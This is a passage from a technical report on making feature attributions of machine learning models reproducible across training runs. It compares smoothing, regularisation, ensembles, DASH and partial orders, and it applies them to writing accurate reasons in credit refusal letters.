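Nonlinearity had the most prominent effect. ReLU units and max-pooling each lowered the ratio considerably. Multi-layer linear networks were noisier than linear models with a convex training problem, so part of the noise seems to come from non-convex training rather than from the shape of the final function.

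The convex linear models had by far the highest ratios. But their gradients are the same for every image, so a developer who chooses a linear model gives up image-specific explanations and usually some accuracy on images.

The effect of depth also depends on the explanation method. On the ten-class photographs, moving from ResNet18 to the much deeper ResNet101 lowered the ratio for input gradients from 0.59 to 0.44 but raised it for top-layer GradCAM from 2.36 to 3.17. The type of normalisation layer had little effect.

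### Networks with a bounded rate of change

A 1-Lipschitz network satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs, so its gradient is never longer than 1. One way to build such a network is to divide each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value and use activations with a slope of at most 1. No layer can then stretch a distance, and neither can the whole network.

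The 1-Lipschitz constraint alone does not determine the gradient's direction. Dividing the logits of both ripple models by $\sqrt{2}$ makes them 1-Lipschitz without changing any decisions or the angle between their gradients. The constraint can still help during training if the loss decreases as the gap between the classes' scores grows. A ripple with slope 0.6 in an irrelevant feature then limits the slope in the relevant one to 0.8, since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, so the ripple increases the loss.

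Fel and colleagues compared 1-Lipschitz networks with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using their five-fold procedure, in which any two models of the same kind shared three quarters of their training images. MeGe, which measures how closely explanations agree when both models are right, was higher for the 1-Lipschitz networks with every explanation method except GradCAM++. The table gives ReCo, which measures how well the distance between two explanations separates cases where both models are right from cases where only one is.

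| Explanation method | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| GradCAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The rise in MeGe is the more direct evidence of reproducibility, because ReCo can be high even when explanations from two correct models are far apart. The improvement is large for gradient-based methods, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the Lipschitz constraint from the effects of other differences between the two kinds of network.

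It also leaves unclear how much less accurate a constrained network is than the best ordinary one, which a developer needs to know. All the networks had accuracies of 78 ± 4 percent. Matching them this way makes the comparison fairer, but a well-trained ResNet-18 can exceed 90 percent on CIFAR-10.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) also links the 1-Lipschitz property to explanations that align with human reasoning. This benefit is separate from reproducibility, since explanations from two runs could each highlight a sensible but different part of an object.

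### Smoothing the explanation itself

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, needs no retraining. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove that the result is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original output averaged over the same noise. Their proof uses the identity

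$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x+z)\bigr] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{E}\bigl[z\,f(x+z)\bigr], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The right-hand side contains only outputs, so it gives a bound that plain gradients lack. If two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, the difference between their SmoothGrad explanations has length at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\delta/\sigma$, or about $0.8\,\delta/\sigma$.

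The gradients of the larger ripple models are perpendicular at $x_1 = 0$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ raises their cosine similarity there only to 0.12, but $\sigma = 0.2$ raises it to 0.96. With that much noise, however, most of the attribution to feature 1 disappears, as it did with LIME.

Smoothing averages over nearby inputs and, like a class average, cannot remove an error shared by all the inputs it averages. The gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ of the two linear models stay the same at any noise level.

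#### The trade-off between stability and fidelity

Ye and Farnia analyse the trade-off for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Their stability error measures how much replacing one training record can change the expected distance between a model's explanation and the average explanation over training sets. For SmoothGrad, their upper bound on this error is the bound for plain gradients times a factor proportional to

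$$\sigma^{-1/(\beta c + 1)}$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the training loss changes with the weights, and training step $t$ has a size of at most $c/t$. Their introduction describes the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the theorem gives that rate only when $\beta c$ is close to zero. With $\beta c = 1$, it takes four times as much noise to halve the bound.

Fidelity error is the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed explanations of the same model. Its bound grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of input features. This definition treats the plain gradient as the correct explanation, but SmoothGrad accurately explains the smoothed model, so whether the difference counts as an error depends on what the explanation is for. Ye and Farnia suggest prioritizing fidelity when debugging a misclassification and stability when looking for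 patterns in the data. A lender explaining one applicant's denial is closer to the first case, because the reasons must describe the model that made the decision.

To test the effect of smoothing, they trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images, a severe test because the sets had no images in common. The table compares the networks' explanations of the same test images, without smoothing and with $\sigma$ equal to 15 percent of the range of pixel values. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the 500 top-ranked pixels.

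| Method | Structural similarity, plain | Structural similarity, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| GradCAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.127 | 0.221 |

For input gradients, an overlap of 0.061 means the two lists share about 57 of their 500 pixels, and 0.122 means about 109. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, two random lists would share about 5. Smoothing nearly doubled the agreement, but almost four fifths of the top pixels still differed.

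The overlap is better evidence than the straight-line distance in Ye and Farnia's main plots, because smoothing tends to shrink gradients and shorter vectors lie closer together. Smoothing also increased the overlap between networks with different training recipes or architectures. Across ten networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet, more noise made the explanations vary less between networks but moved them further from the unsmoothed ones.

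Woerl and colleagues' results are more mixed. Smoothing integrated gradients raised the signal-to-noise ratio on CIFAR-10 for all three of their architectures. On the ten-class photographs, the ratio barely changed for two architectures and fell from 0.58 to 0.47 for ResNet101. They used only 50 images to calculate each smoothed ratio, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Smoothing an input gradient with 100 noisy copies takes 100 gradient calculations instead of one. It also introduces explainer noise.

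### Methods tested by changing the input

#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst small change to each training input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le r} \mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon, y; \theta)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $r$ for the largest change allowed. For small $r$, this is approximately the ordinary loss plus $r$ times the length of its gradient with respect to the input. Training therefore favours shorter gradients, which may explain part of the difference that Wang and colleagues' study of boundary normals found between standard and adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, where the difference was even larger than on ImageNet, the average distance between the gradient at an input and the gradient at the nearest boundary point fell from about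 60 with standard training to 1.2 with adversarial training.

Adversarial training may also make attributions more reproducible, because its penalty on length is smaller for the weights $(1, 1)$, with length 1.41, than for $(1.5, 0.5)$, with length 1.58. Like a ridge penalty, it therefore discourages an arbitrary division of credit between correlated features. But the boundary study did not compare adversarially trained networks from different runs. Adversarial training also requires an inner search for the worst change at every training step, and it often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

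#### Curvature penalties and smooth activations

*Smoothed Geometry* proposes a penalty on the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. The curvature in every direction is contained in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue $\xi_{\max}$ limits how fast the gradient changes near the input. Training minimises

$$\mathrm{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta) + \beta s\,\xi_{\max}(x)\bigr]$$

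where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty and $s$ adjusts its scale. A ReLU network is linear within each region, so its logits have no second derivatives there. The researchers therefore use a formula that includes only the curvature from converting logits into probabilities. With two classes it reduces to

$$\xi_{\max} = p(1-p)\,\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $f$ is the logit. The penalty thus acts on the gradient's length, most strongly where the model is uncertain, and a network can also lower it by becoming more confident. It does not directly measure how far the gradient turns from one linear region to the next.

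The researchers tested the penalty by attacking 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the attack searches for a small change that displaces the 20 top-ranked pixels without changing the predicted label. The table gives the cosine distance between the gradient-times-input explanations before and after the attack, averaged over attack strengths. IG-NORM is an earlier penalty on changes in integrated gradients.

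| Training | Cosine distance after attack | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.23 | not reported | not reported |
| Curvature penalty | 0.15 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.18 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.04 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

IG-NORM made explanations the least sensitive to the input, but its accuracy was far lower. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues also found its training sensitive to the initial weights and reported the best of several attempts. A method can therefore make explanations less sensitive to the input even when its training depends heavily on the seed. In a separate 25-epoch test, strengthening the curvature penalty from $\beta = 0.3$ to $\beta = 0.9$ also lowered training accuracy from 81 percent to 62 percent.

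They trained 11 networks with the same penalty to see how much the attack's results varied. Comparing the networks' explanations of the same images could have tested reproducibility, but the paper compares only their robustness scores.

Replacing ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{b}\log(1 + e^{bx})$, also reduces curvature. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while softplus's slope changes at a rate of at most $b/4$. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that softplus makes gradient explanations less sensitive to the input, and that in a network with one hidden layer it approximates SmoothGrad.

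Some evidence from retraining suggests that softplus helps little. Woerl and colleagues used softplus in VGG19, an older image architecture, and its input gradients had a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.585, almost the same as the 0.589 for ResNet18 with ReLU. They did not compare softplus and ReLU in the same architecture on the same data, so softplus could still have a modest benefit.

#### Penalties on local linear explanations

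Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, propose ExpO, which trains a model to be easy to approximate with a straight line around each training record. At each training step, ExpO-Fidelity does the following for a record $x$:

1. It samples $m$ points $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$ around $x$ and computes the model's output at each.
2. It fits a linear model to those outputs by least squares.
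3. It adds the mean squared error of the fit to the loss, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$.

LIME should then depend less on which points it samples, and neighbouring inputs should get similar explanations. On seven regression datasets, ExpO-Fidelity reduced the error of LIME's local approximation by 28 to 97 percent. It also reduced the average squared change in LIME's explanation between neighbouring inputs by 74 to 97 percent. Prediction error fell or stayed about the same.

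The explanations were also more useful in a study with 54 participants, who needed an average of 8.0 changes to a house's features to bring its predicted price into a target range, compared with 11.5 for an ordinary model.

The linear fit needs at least as many sampled points as features, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of features. A faster version varies one randomly chosen feature at a time. It halved the time per training step on a dataset with 90 features, but generally improved the explanations less than the full version did.

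ExpO's penalty is zero for every linear model, so it is the same for $(1, 1)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$. It can remove ripples that differ between runs, but not an arbitrary division of credit between correlated features. Plumb and colleagues ran 20 trials on each dataset and used them to calculate standard errors, but did not compare explanations of the same record across trials.

#### Consistency under image transformations

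In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tune image networks to rely on the same part of an object after a transformation such as a flip. Their method searches for a small set of image regions enough to support the correct label. It then transforms the image, repeats the search, and penalises the network if the corresponding regions do not rank first in the same order.

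For a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the new method raised the overlap between explanations of original and flipped images from 0.14 to 0.27 on a 100-class version of ImageNet and lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. Two earlier methods that align gradient-based maps left the overlap at 0.14 and 0.13 and lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point. Training on ImageNet with the new method took 5.4 hours per epoch, compared with 2.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The new method also made the highlighted regions smaller, and the overlap score penalises large regions, so part of the increase may come from the smaller regions.

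These comparisons are between two versions of an image, not two training runs. If one network recognised dogs by their ears and another by their tails, each could give consistent explanations when an image was flipped, but the two networks' explanations would highlight different parts of the same photograph.

### Testing a method across seeds

A developer can test any of these methods by training models with and without the method, then applying the earlier measurement procedure to both groups. Several of the methods make gradients smaller, so rankings or cosine similarity are again safer measures than distances.

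The similarity between one model's explanations for different inputs is an important baseline here too. Suppose a penalty raises the similarity between runs' explanations for the same applicant from 0.5 to 0.8, but also raises the similarity between different applicants' explanations from 0.1 to 0.75. The explanations now reproduce better mainly because every applicant gets nearly the same one.

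## Combining several trained models and deciding what to report

Without changing the training method, a developer can train several models and average their attributions for the same input. This consensus attribution varies less than the attribution from any one model, but it may not match the model that made the decision.

### Averaging over training runs

Take one feature at one input. In run $r$ its attribution is $\mu + e_r$, where $\mu$ is the average over all possible runs and the run's error $e_r$ has variance $v$. If $M$ runs are independent, their errors are uncorrelated and

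$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{r=1}^{M} e_r\Bigr) = \frac{v}{M}$$

The standard deviation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$ while the mean stays the same, so a signal-to-noise ratio of $s$ becomes $s\sqrt{M}$.

This also reduces the shared error, which averaging over inputs cannot remove, because each independent run has a different one. For an average over both $n$ inputs and $M$ runs, with an average correlation of $c$ between errors at different inputs, the variance is

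$$\frac{1}{M}\Bigl(cv + \frac{(1-c)\,v}{n}\Bigr)$$

With $v = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, as in the earlier example, 25 models at a single input give a more precise result than one model averaged over a million inputs:

| Average over | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| One model, one input | 1.00 |
| One model, 100 inputs | 0.33 |
| One model, a million inputs | 0.32 |
| 25 models, one input | 0.20 |
| 25 models, 100 inputs | 0.07 |

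Averaging reduces only the error that differs between runs. If every run uses the same data, the error due to that data sample stays in the average. Suppose the seed contributes a variance of 0.8 and the data sample 0.2. The variance of the average over $M$ runs is then $0.2 + 0.8/M$, which never falls below 0.2. For L2-regularised logistic regression on fixed data, all the runs are identical, so averaging does nothing. Resampling the same records makes the runs differ but adds no information about the population.

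Averaging also can't make the individual runs agree. If half of all runs give a feature an attribution of +1 and the other half −1, the consensus attribution approaches zero as $M$ grows, although no model gives a value near zero.

### How many models an image needs

Averaging the maps from $(t/s)^2$ models raises the signal-to-noise ratio from $s$ to a target $t$. The input gradients of ResNet18 on the ten-class photographs had a ratio of 0.59, so reaching a ratio of 3 would take $(3/0.59)^2 \approx 26$ models. By the earlier formula, two independent averages of 26 maps would have a cosine similarity of about 0.90, compared with 0.26 for two single maps.

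The true number of models is probably slightly higher, because Woerl and colleagues estimated the signal from the average of 30 maps, which still contains a thirtieth of the noise variance. Subtracting $1/30$ from the squared ratio lowers the ratio from 0.59 to about 0.56 and raises the number of models to 29.

Woerl and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging. Using the square-root rule, they calculate that 30 networks improve the ratio 5.5-fold and 50 networks 7-fold, and they state that this raises every ratio they measured well above 1. That is doubtful for the noisiest combination, SHAP on the VGG19 architecture with CIFAR-10 images. Its measured ratio was 0.25, but a large part of that is leftover noise. The same correction lowers it to about 0.17, so 30 networks would raise it to roughly 0.95 and 50 networks to 1.2.

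In one of their examples, a photograph of a golf ball, the area that a single network's gradient highlighted had almost no overlap with the area highlighted in the average map. They also generated images that maximise the score of a class. Averaging the gradients of 20 networks often gave cleaner images, with more complete features of the class, than using one network.

Maps seem to vary partly because networks rely on different features of the same object. The average map then combines features that perhaps no single network uses together. Woerl and colleagues accept this because they want to learn about the data. Their motivating example is a researcher who trains a classifier on tumour tissue to find out which visible features predict the patient's outcome. They also warn that averaging over seeds does not remove the influence of the architecture or hyperparameters.

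### Ensembles that can abstain

Black and colleagues combine the predictions as well as the explanations. Each model in their selective ensemble votes on the label, and the ensemble applies a binomial test to the two labels with the most votes. The test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both labels were equally probable. The ensemble returns the majority label if that probability is at most 5 percent and abstains otherwise.

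An ensemble of five models always abstains at this threshold, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance $2 \times 0.5^5 = 6.25$ percent of the time. To return a label, ten models need a majority of at least 9 to 1, and 20 models need at least 15 to 5. Ensembles of 20 models that differed in their random seeds abstained on 1.4 to 3.6 percent of inputs in six datasets and on 16.5 percent in German Credit. Whenever two ensembles both returned a label for a test input, the labels agreed.

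For the explanation, Black and colleagues average the models' gradients towards the majority label. On average, this doubled the agreement between explanations on their main measures. They describe the increase as linear in the number of models, but it has to level off, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. If two single models' attributions have a Pearson correlation of $r$ and the runs are independent, two averages of $M$ models should have a correlation of about

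$$\frac{Mr}{1 + (M-1)r}$$

For German Credit, where $r$ was 0.28, this gives 0.66 with 5 models, 0.85 with 15 and 0.89 with 20.

Abstaining made the explanations even more consistent on German Credit, where it removed many inputs. But the ensemble abstains only when the models disagree about the label. If all 20 models predict a refusal but each has a different explanation, the ensemble returns a refusal and the average of the 20 explanations.

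### Training the members to agree

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, try to make the models agree before averaging them. Their explanation ensemble contains ten networks that differ in the random seed or the order of the training data, plus a small additional network called a discriminator. The discriminator receives a SHAP explanation and guesses which of the ten networks produced it. Training alternates between two steps:

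1. In one epoch, only the discriminator learns, so it gets better at telling the networks' explanations apart.
2. In the next, only the ten networks learn. They minimise their prediction loss minus $\beta$ times the discriminator's loss, which rewards explanations that the discriminator cannot tell apart. Watson and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1.

The ensemble averages the ten outputs. The table compares it with single networks on four tasks that use health records and two that use genetic data. Consistency is the classifier-based score $C$ described earlier, whose maximum is 1. Performance is $R^2$ for the blood sugar level and a percentage score for the other tasks.

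| Task | $C$, single | $C$, ensemble | Performance, single | Performance, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.12 | 0.45 | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| High blood sugar (yes or no) | 0.59 | 0.94 | 83.1 | 72.3 |
| Blood sugar level | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.02 | 0.10 | 78.0 | 77.3 |
| Type of DNA | 0.34 | 0.56 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Biological kingdom | 0.22 | 0.29 | 85.3 | 89.1 |

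Watson and colleagues report a gain of 315 percent for deaths in intensive care, the largest of the six. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 99 to 95 percent, so the explanations of two ensembles were still easy to tell apart. The gain for the yes-or-no blood sugar task is much more useful, because accuracy fell from 71 to 53 percent, but performance on the task also fell by almost 11 points.

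The published table has no column for ordinary ensembles, so it does not separate the effect of the discriminator from the effect of averaging. A further test suggests averaging matters a great deal. When Watson and colleagues took one network at random from each explanation ensemble, its consistency was lower than that of an ordinary single network on five of the six tasks. This is plausible, because the discriminator pushes the ten networks within an ensemble towards the same explanation, but has no such effect across separately trained ensembles. Joint training also makes the ten networks' errors dependent on each other, so the square-root rule no longer applies.

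### DASH

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, a method that does not change the deployed model. The developer trains $M$ models with different seeds, calculates each model's global SHAP attributions, and averages them across models. The developer then tests which features have a reliable order.

For two features, let $D_r$ be the difference between their attributions in model $r$, with mean $\bar D$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ over the models. The test statistic is

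$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

If $Z$ is below 1.96, the developer reports the two features as tied. The test is necessary because the averages of two interchangeable features are almost never exactly equal.

Caraker and colleagues recommend five models for a first test and at least 25 for the consensus. With five models, a cutoff of 1.96 is too lenient. If the differences are normally distributed and the true gap is zero, $Z$ exceeds it about 12 percent of the time, and the cutoff that lowers this to 5 percent is 2.78. Ten features make 45 pairs, so even with the correct cutoff, about two pairs would exceed it by chance if all ten features were equally important.

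#### What a significant result means

The paper also states that a pair with $Z$ of at least 1.96 has a flip rate of at most about 2.5 percent. That does not follow from its formula, which puts the flip rate between single models at $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$. For $Z = 1.96$, the formula gives 19 percent with five models and 35 percent with 25. A significant result shows which feature has the larger average over runs, but a single deployed model can still have the opposite order. With enough models, even a tiny average gap becomes significant.

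#### How many models DASH needs

If the true gap is $\Delta$ and the difference has standard deviation $\sigma$ over runs, an average of $M$ models puts the features in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$. Keeping this below 5 percent requires

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 percent of the time. Caraker and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Any procedure that distinguishes a gap of zero from a gap of $\Delta$, with at most a one-in-three chance of error in either case, needs at least $\sigma^2/(8\Delta^2)$ models. The proof treats each trained model as one noisy observation of the gap, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut that uses other information, such as the shape of the loss.

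For the largest perimeter and largest area in the breast cancer data, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so the lower bound is 6 models and the formula gives about 120. Even 120 would usually be too few for the test to separate the two features, because the expected $Z$ is only 1.64. Caraker and colleagues calculate that detecting a gap with a probability of two thirds takes about $5.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, or 253 here. For a pair this close, reporting a tie is more sensible than training hundreds of models.

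#### Results

The paper's summary promises a flip rate below 1 percent with 25 models, but several of its own results are higher:

- In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, DASH with 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. Resampling the explanations of one model left it at 18.8 percent.
- In Taiwanese credit card data, the bill amounts for two consecutive months still had a flip rate of 16 percent with 25 models.
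- For the perimeter and area pair, the rate was 45 percent with one model, 30 percent with 25 and zero with 50. Only 50 models existed, so if each consensus used 50 different ones, every consensus was the same and could not flip.

The same caution applies to the simulated lender described earlier, where the top reason for denial varied between models for 43 percent of denied applicants. Caraker and colleagues report that DASH made the top reason completely stable, with income features tied in 12 percent of cases. If the consensus used all 25 of the models they trained, there was no second consensus to compare it with.

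DASH averages absolute values, which suits global attributions but not a letter to one applicant. A feature that counts for the applicant in half the models and against them in the other half would look important. For a single prediction, the developer should average the signed attributions and apply the test to those averages.

### When the average matches no model

Suppose two equally accurate models give three features the attributions (1.0, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1.0, 0.6). The average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), so the third feature ranks first in the average although it ranks second in both models. A letter explaining the decision would be wrong to cite the third feature as the main reason, whichever model was used.

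Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, reconstructed a published workflow that reports 50 genes from averaged explanations, and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. Even the closest refit included only 23 of the 50 reported genes in its list, and no gene appeared in all 20 lists. Evaluating every refit on the same patients did not restore agreement, so the models themselves differed.

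In a second experiment, which gave a less extreme result, Bensmail simulated researchers who average explanations over a range of regularisation strengths. The reported list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest fitted model, but which model was closest depended on where the researcher had centred the range (Spearman correlation 0.92 over 350 simulated researchers). Only the most strongly penalised models ranked a certain 11 genes highly. A conventional range recovered about three of these genes, and a range centred on those models recovered about nine. Choosing the genes that recur most often across models, instead of averaging, did not prevent the loss of such genes in the conditions Bensmail tested.

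Averaging can give a consensus that estimates the mean well even when every single model is far from it. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59, a single attribution map has a cosine similarity of only about 0.51 with the true mean map. A low overlap such as 23 of 50 could therefore come from noise around one explanation or from several distinct explanations. The overlap alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but in both, the consensus list describes any one model poorly.

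Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A lender that used one model to refuse an applicant has to explain that model. The other models are useful only for checking whether its reasons would change with retraining. Caraker and colleagues suggest using the DASH consensus in letters to refused applicants, but they stress that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, so the consensus may cite a reason that this model did not use. They give better advice for debugging a deployed model, which is to report both the consensus and the model's own SHAP values, with a warning that the latter are unstable.

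The objection no longer applies if the lender deploys the ensemble itself. Gradients, integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, and exact SHAP values with a fixed background are linear in the model, so, as Laberge and colleagues note, the average of the models' attributions is exactly the attribution of the averaged model. If the lender averages the two models' outputs in the example above, the third feature does contribute most to the combined score. This equality holds only if the lender explains the same quantity that it averages, so it fails if the lender averages probabilities but explains the logit, or decides by majority vote. An ensemble of 26 models also needs 26 times as much computation for each prediction as a single model.

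For a researcher who wants to learn about the data, no single model is special, and an average over several models is a natural summary. But the gene results show that the choice of models affects the answer, so the researcher should report which models were averaged and how closely the nearest one matches the average.

### Orderings on which every model agrees

*Partial Order in Chaos*, the study by Laberge and colleagues, avoids averaging. Its partial order contains only statements that are true of every model within a chosen tolerance of error. For one prediction, the method has three steps:

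1. Check that all the models put the prediction on the same side of the average prediction. If they don't, there is no common question to explain.
2. Keep the features whose attribution has the same sign in every model.
3. Among these, rank one feature above another only if its attribution is at least as large in size in every model.

#### A worked example

For linear regression, the whole set of models can be checked without training any of them. Let $\hat w$ be the best weights, $S$ the covariance matrix of the features, and $\varepsilon$ the largest permitted increase in mean squared error. Across all models within the tolerance, a combination of weights $a \cdot w$ takes values in the range

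$$a \cdot \hat w \pm \sqrt{\varepsilon\; a^{\top} S^{-1} a}$$

The earlier example had two features with weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. We now add two features with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 that are uncorrelated with everything else. All features have mean 0 and variance 1. The applicant's values are 1, 1.2, 1 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.025.

| Quantity | Best model | Range over all models | Agreement |
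|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to feature 1 | 1.0 | 0.49 to 1.51 | Positive |
| Attribution to feature 2 | 1.2 | 0.59 to 1.81 | Positive |
| Attribution to feature 3 | 0.3 | 0.14 to 0.46 | Positive |
| Attribution to feature 4 | 0.1 | −0.06 to 0.26 | None |
| Feature 2 minus feature 1 | 0.2 | −0.90 to 1.30 | None |
| Feature 1 minus feature 3 | 0.7 | 0.17 to 1.23 | 1 above 3 |
| Feature 2 minus feature 3 | 0.9 | 0.27 to 1.53 | 2 above 3 |

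Features 1 and 2 both rank above feature 3, but neither ranks above the other. Ordering them would require a tolerance below about 0.0008. Feature 4 is excluded because its sign is uncertain.

Laberge and colleagues found the same pattern in five neural networks trained on artificial data, where two features were interchangeable and a fourth had no effect. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first. The fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked them in the opposite order. Averaging would have ranked the second feature higher and hidden the disagreement.

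#### Strengths and costs

Any ordering in the partial order holds for the deployed model, as long as that model is within the tolerance, and for every acceptable replacement. The method avoids the impossibility theorem by leaving some pairs unranked. Laberge and colleagues prove that its orderings also hold in the average attribution and the average rank of any group of models within the tolerance. The partial order therefore never contradicts a consensus, though it contains fewer orderings.

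The partial order may contain very few statements. The developer has to choose how much extra error to tolerate, and a larger tolerance leaves fewer statements. Laberge and colleagues recommend plotting the share of statements that remain against the tolerance and choosing a point where a slight increase would change little. For house prices, they tolerated an extra error of 200 dollars, which they consider negligible. Even so, the predictions for the cheapest house ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars. The lack of a garage clearly lowered that house's predicted price in the best model, but it was left out of the partial order because some models gave it the opposite sign.

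For most neural networks, no formula covers the whole set of possible models, so a developer has to train a sample of them. Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the sample grows. If 2 percent of runs reverse the order of a pair of features, 20 models will all agree on the order 67 percent of the time, but 100 models will do so only 13 percent of the time. Requiring a statement to hold in a fixed share of runs, such as 90 percent, avoids this problem.

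### A procedure for one refused application

The following procedure is for a lender that deploys a single model. It combines the methods above, and no study has tested it as a whole.

1. Before deployment, train a set of comparison models that vary in whatever will vary at the next retraining, such as the seed and the data sample. Keep those that are as accurate as the deployed model. One set serves all applicants.
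2. Check the refusal itself. If many of the comparison models would approve the applicant, the decision depends on the training run, and a person should review it before anyone looks for a reason.
3. Explain the deployed model's score, using enough samples to make explainer noise negligible. Only features that count against the applicant in this model can be reasons.
4. Explain the same application with every comparison model, using the same method, output and reference.
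5. Write down the statement that the letter would make, and count the comparison models in which all of it is true, including both signs and order.
6. Choose what to report from the result.

The number of comparison models limits what the lender can claim. If a statement is true in all of 20 models, the lender can be 95 percent confident that it holds in at least 86 percent of training runs. To claim at least 90 percent with the same confidence, the lender needs 29 models with no exceptions, or 46 with one.

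Suppose that the lender trains 29 comparison models and that all of them would refuse this applicant:

| Feature | Attribution in the deployed model | Counts against the applicant in |
|---|---|---|
| High card balances | +0.62 | 29 of 29 |
| Recent missed payment | +0.55 | 29 of 29 |
| Recent credit inquiries | +0.20 | 24 of 29 |

Card balances rank above the missed payment in 17 of the 29 models, so the lender shouldn't present card balances alone as the main reason. But both rank above every other feature in all 29 models, so the letter can name them as a tied group: "The main reasons were high card balances and a recent missed payment, in no particular order."

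Other results call for other reports:

- **A single reason.** If card balances had ranked first in all 29 models, the letter could name them as the main reason.
- **A tied group.** This is suitable when the leading features keep their signs but change order. If they measure nearly the same thing, such as income and debt relative to income, the lender can also check their total. In the earlier linear example, the main reason changed but the total stayed almost the same.
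- **No reason.** If the leading features change sign between models, the lender has no reason that would survive retraining. The deployed model's own explanation is still a correct description of that model, and the lender should record it as such. Since US law requires specific reasons for a refusal, the model should not refuse this applicant automatically. A person could decide the case, or the lender could use a simpler model whose explanations reproduce better.
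- **A class-level statement.** The lender can add general information, such as "Among the applicants we decline, high card balances are the most common factor. This may not apply to you." It belongs in a separate paragraph or in the model's documentation, where readers will not mistake it for the reason in their case.

#### Why a class-level attribution cannot be the reason

When no individual reason reproduces, putting the more stable class-level attribution in the letter can give the applicant a wrong reason, even if that attribution is identical in every training run.

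Suppose a linear model gives card use a weight of 2 in the logit of default, and the features are independent. Applicants use 40 percent of their credit limit on average, and refused applicants use 70 percent. The class-level SHAP attribution among refused applicants is then $2 \times (0.70 - 0.40) = +0.6$. A refused applicant who uses only 15 percent has an attribution of $2 \times (0.15 - 0.40) = -0.5$, so card use counted in this applicant's favour. A refusal letter that blamed high card balances would be false. It would also be poor advice, because paying off the remaining balance could lower the logit by at most 0.3 and would not address the actual cause of the refusal.
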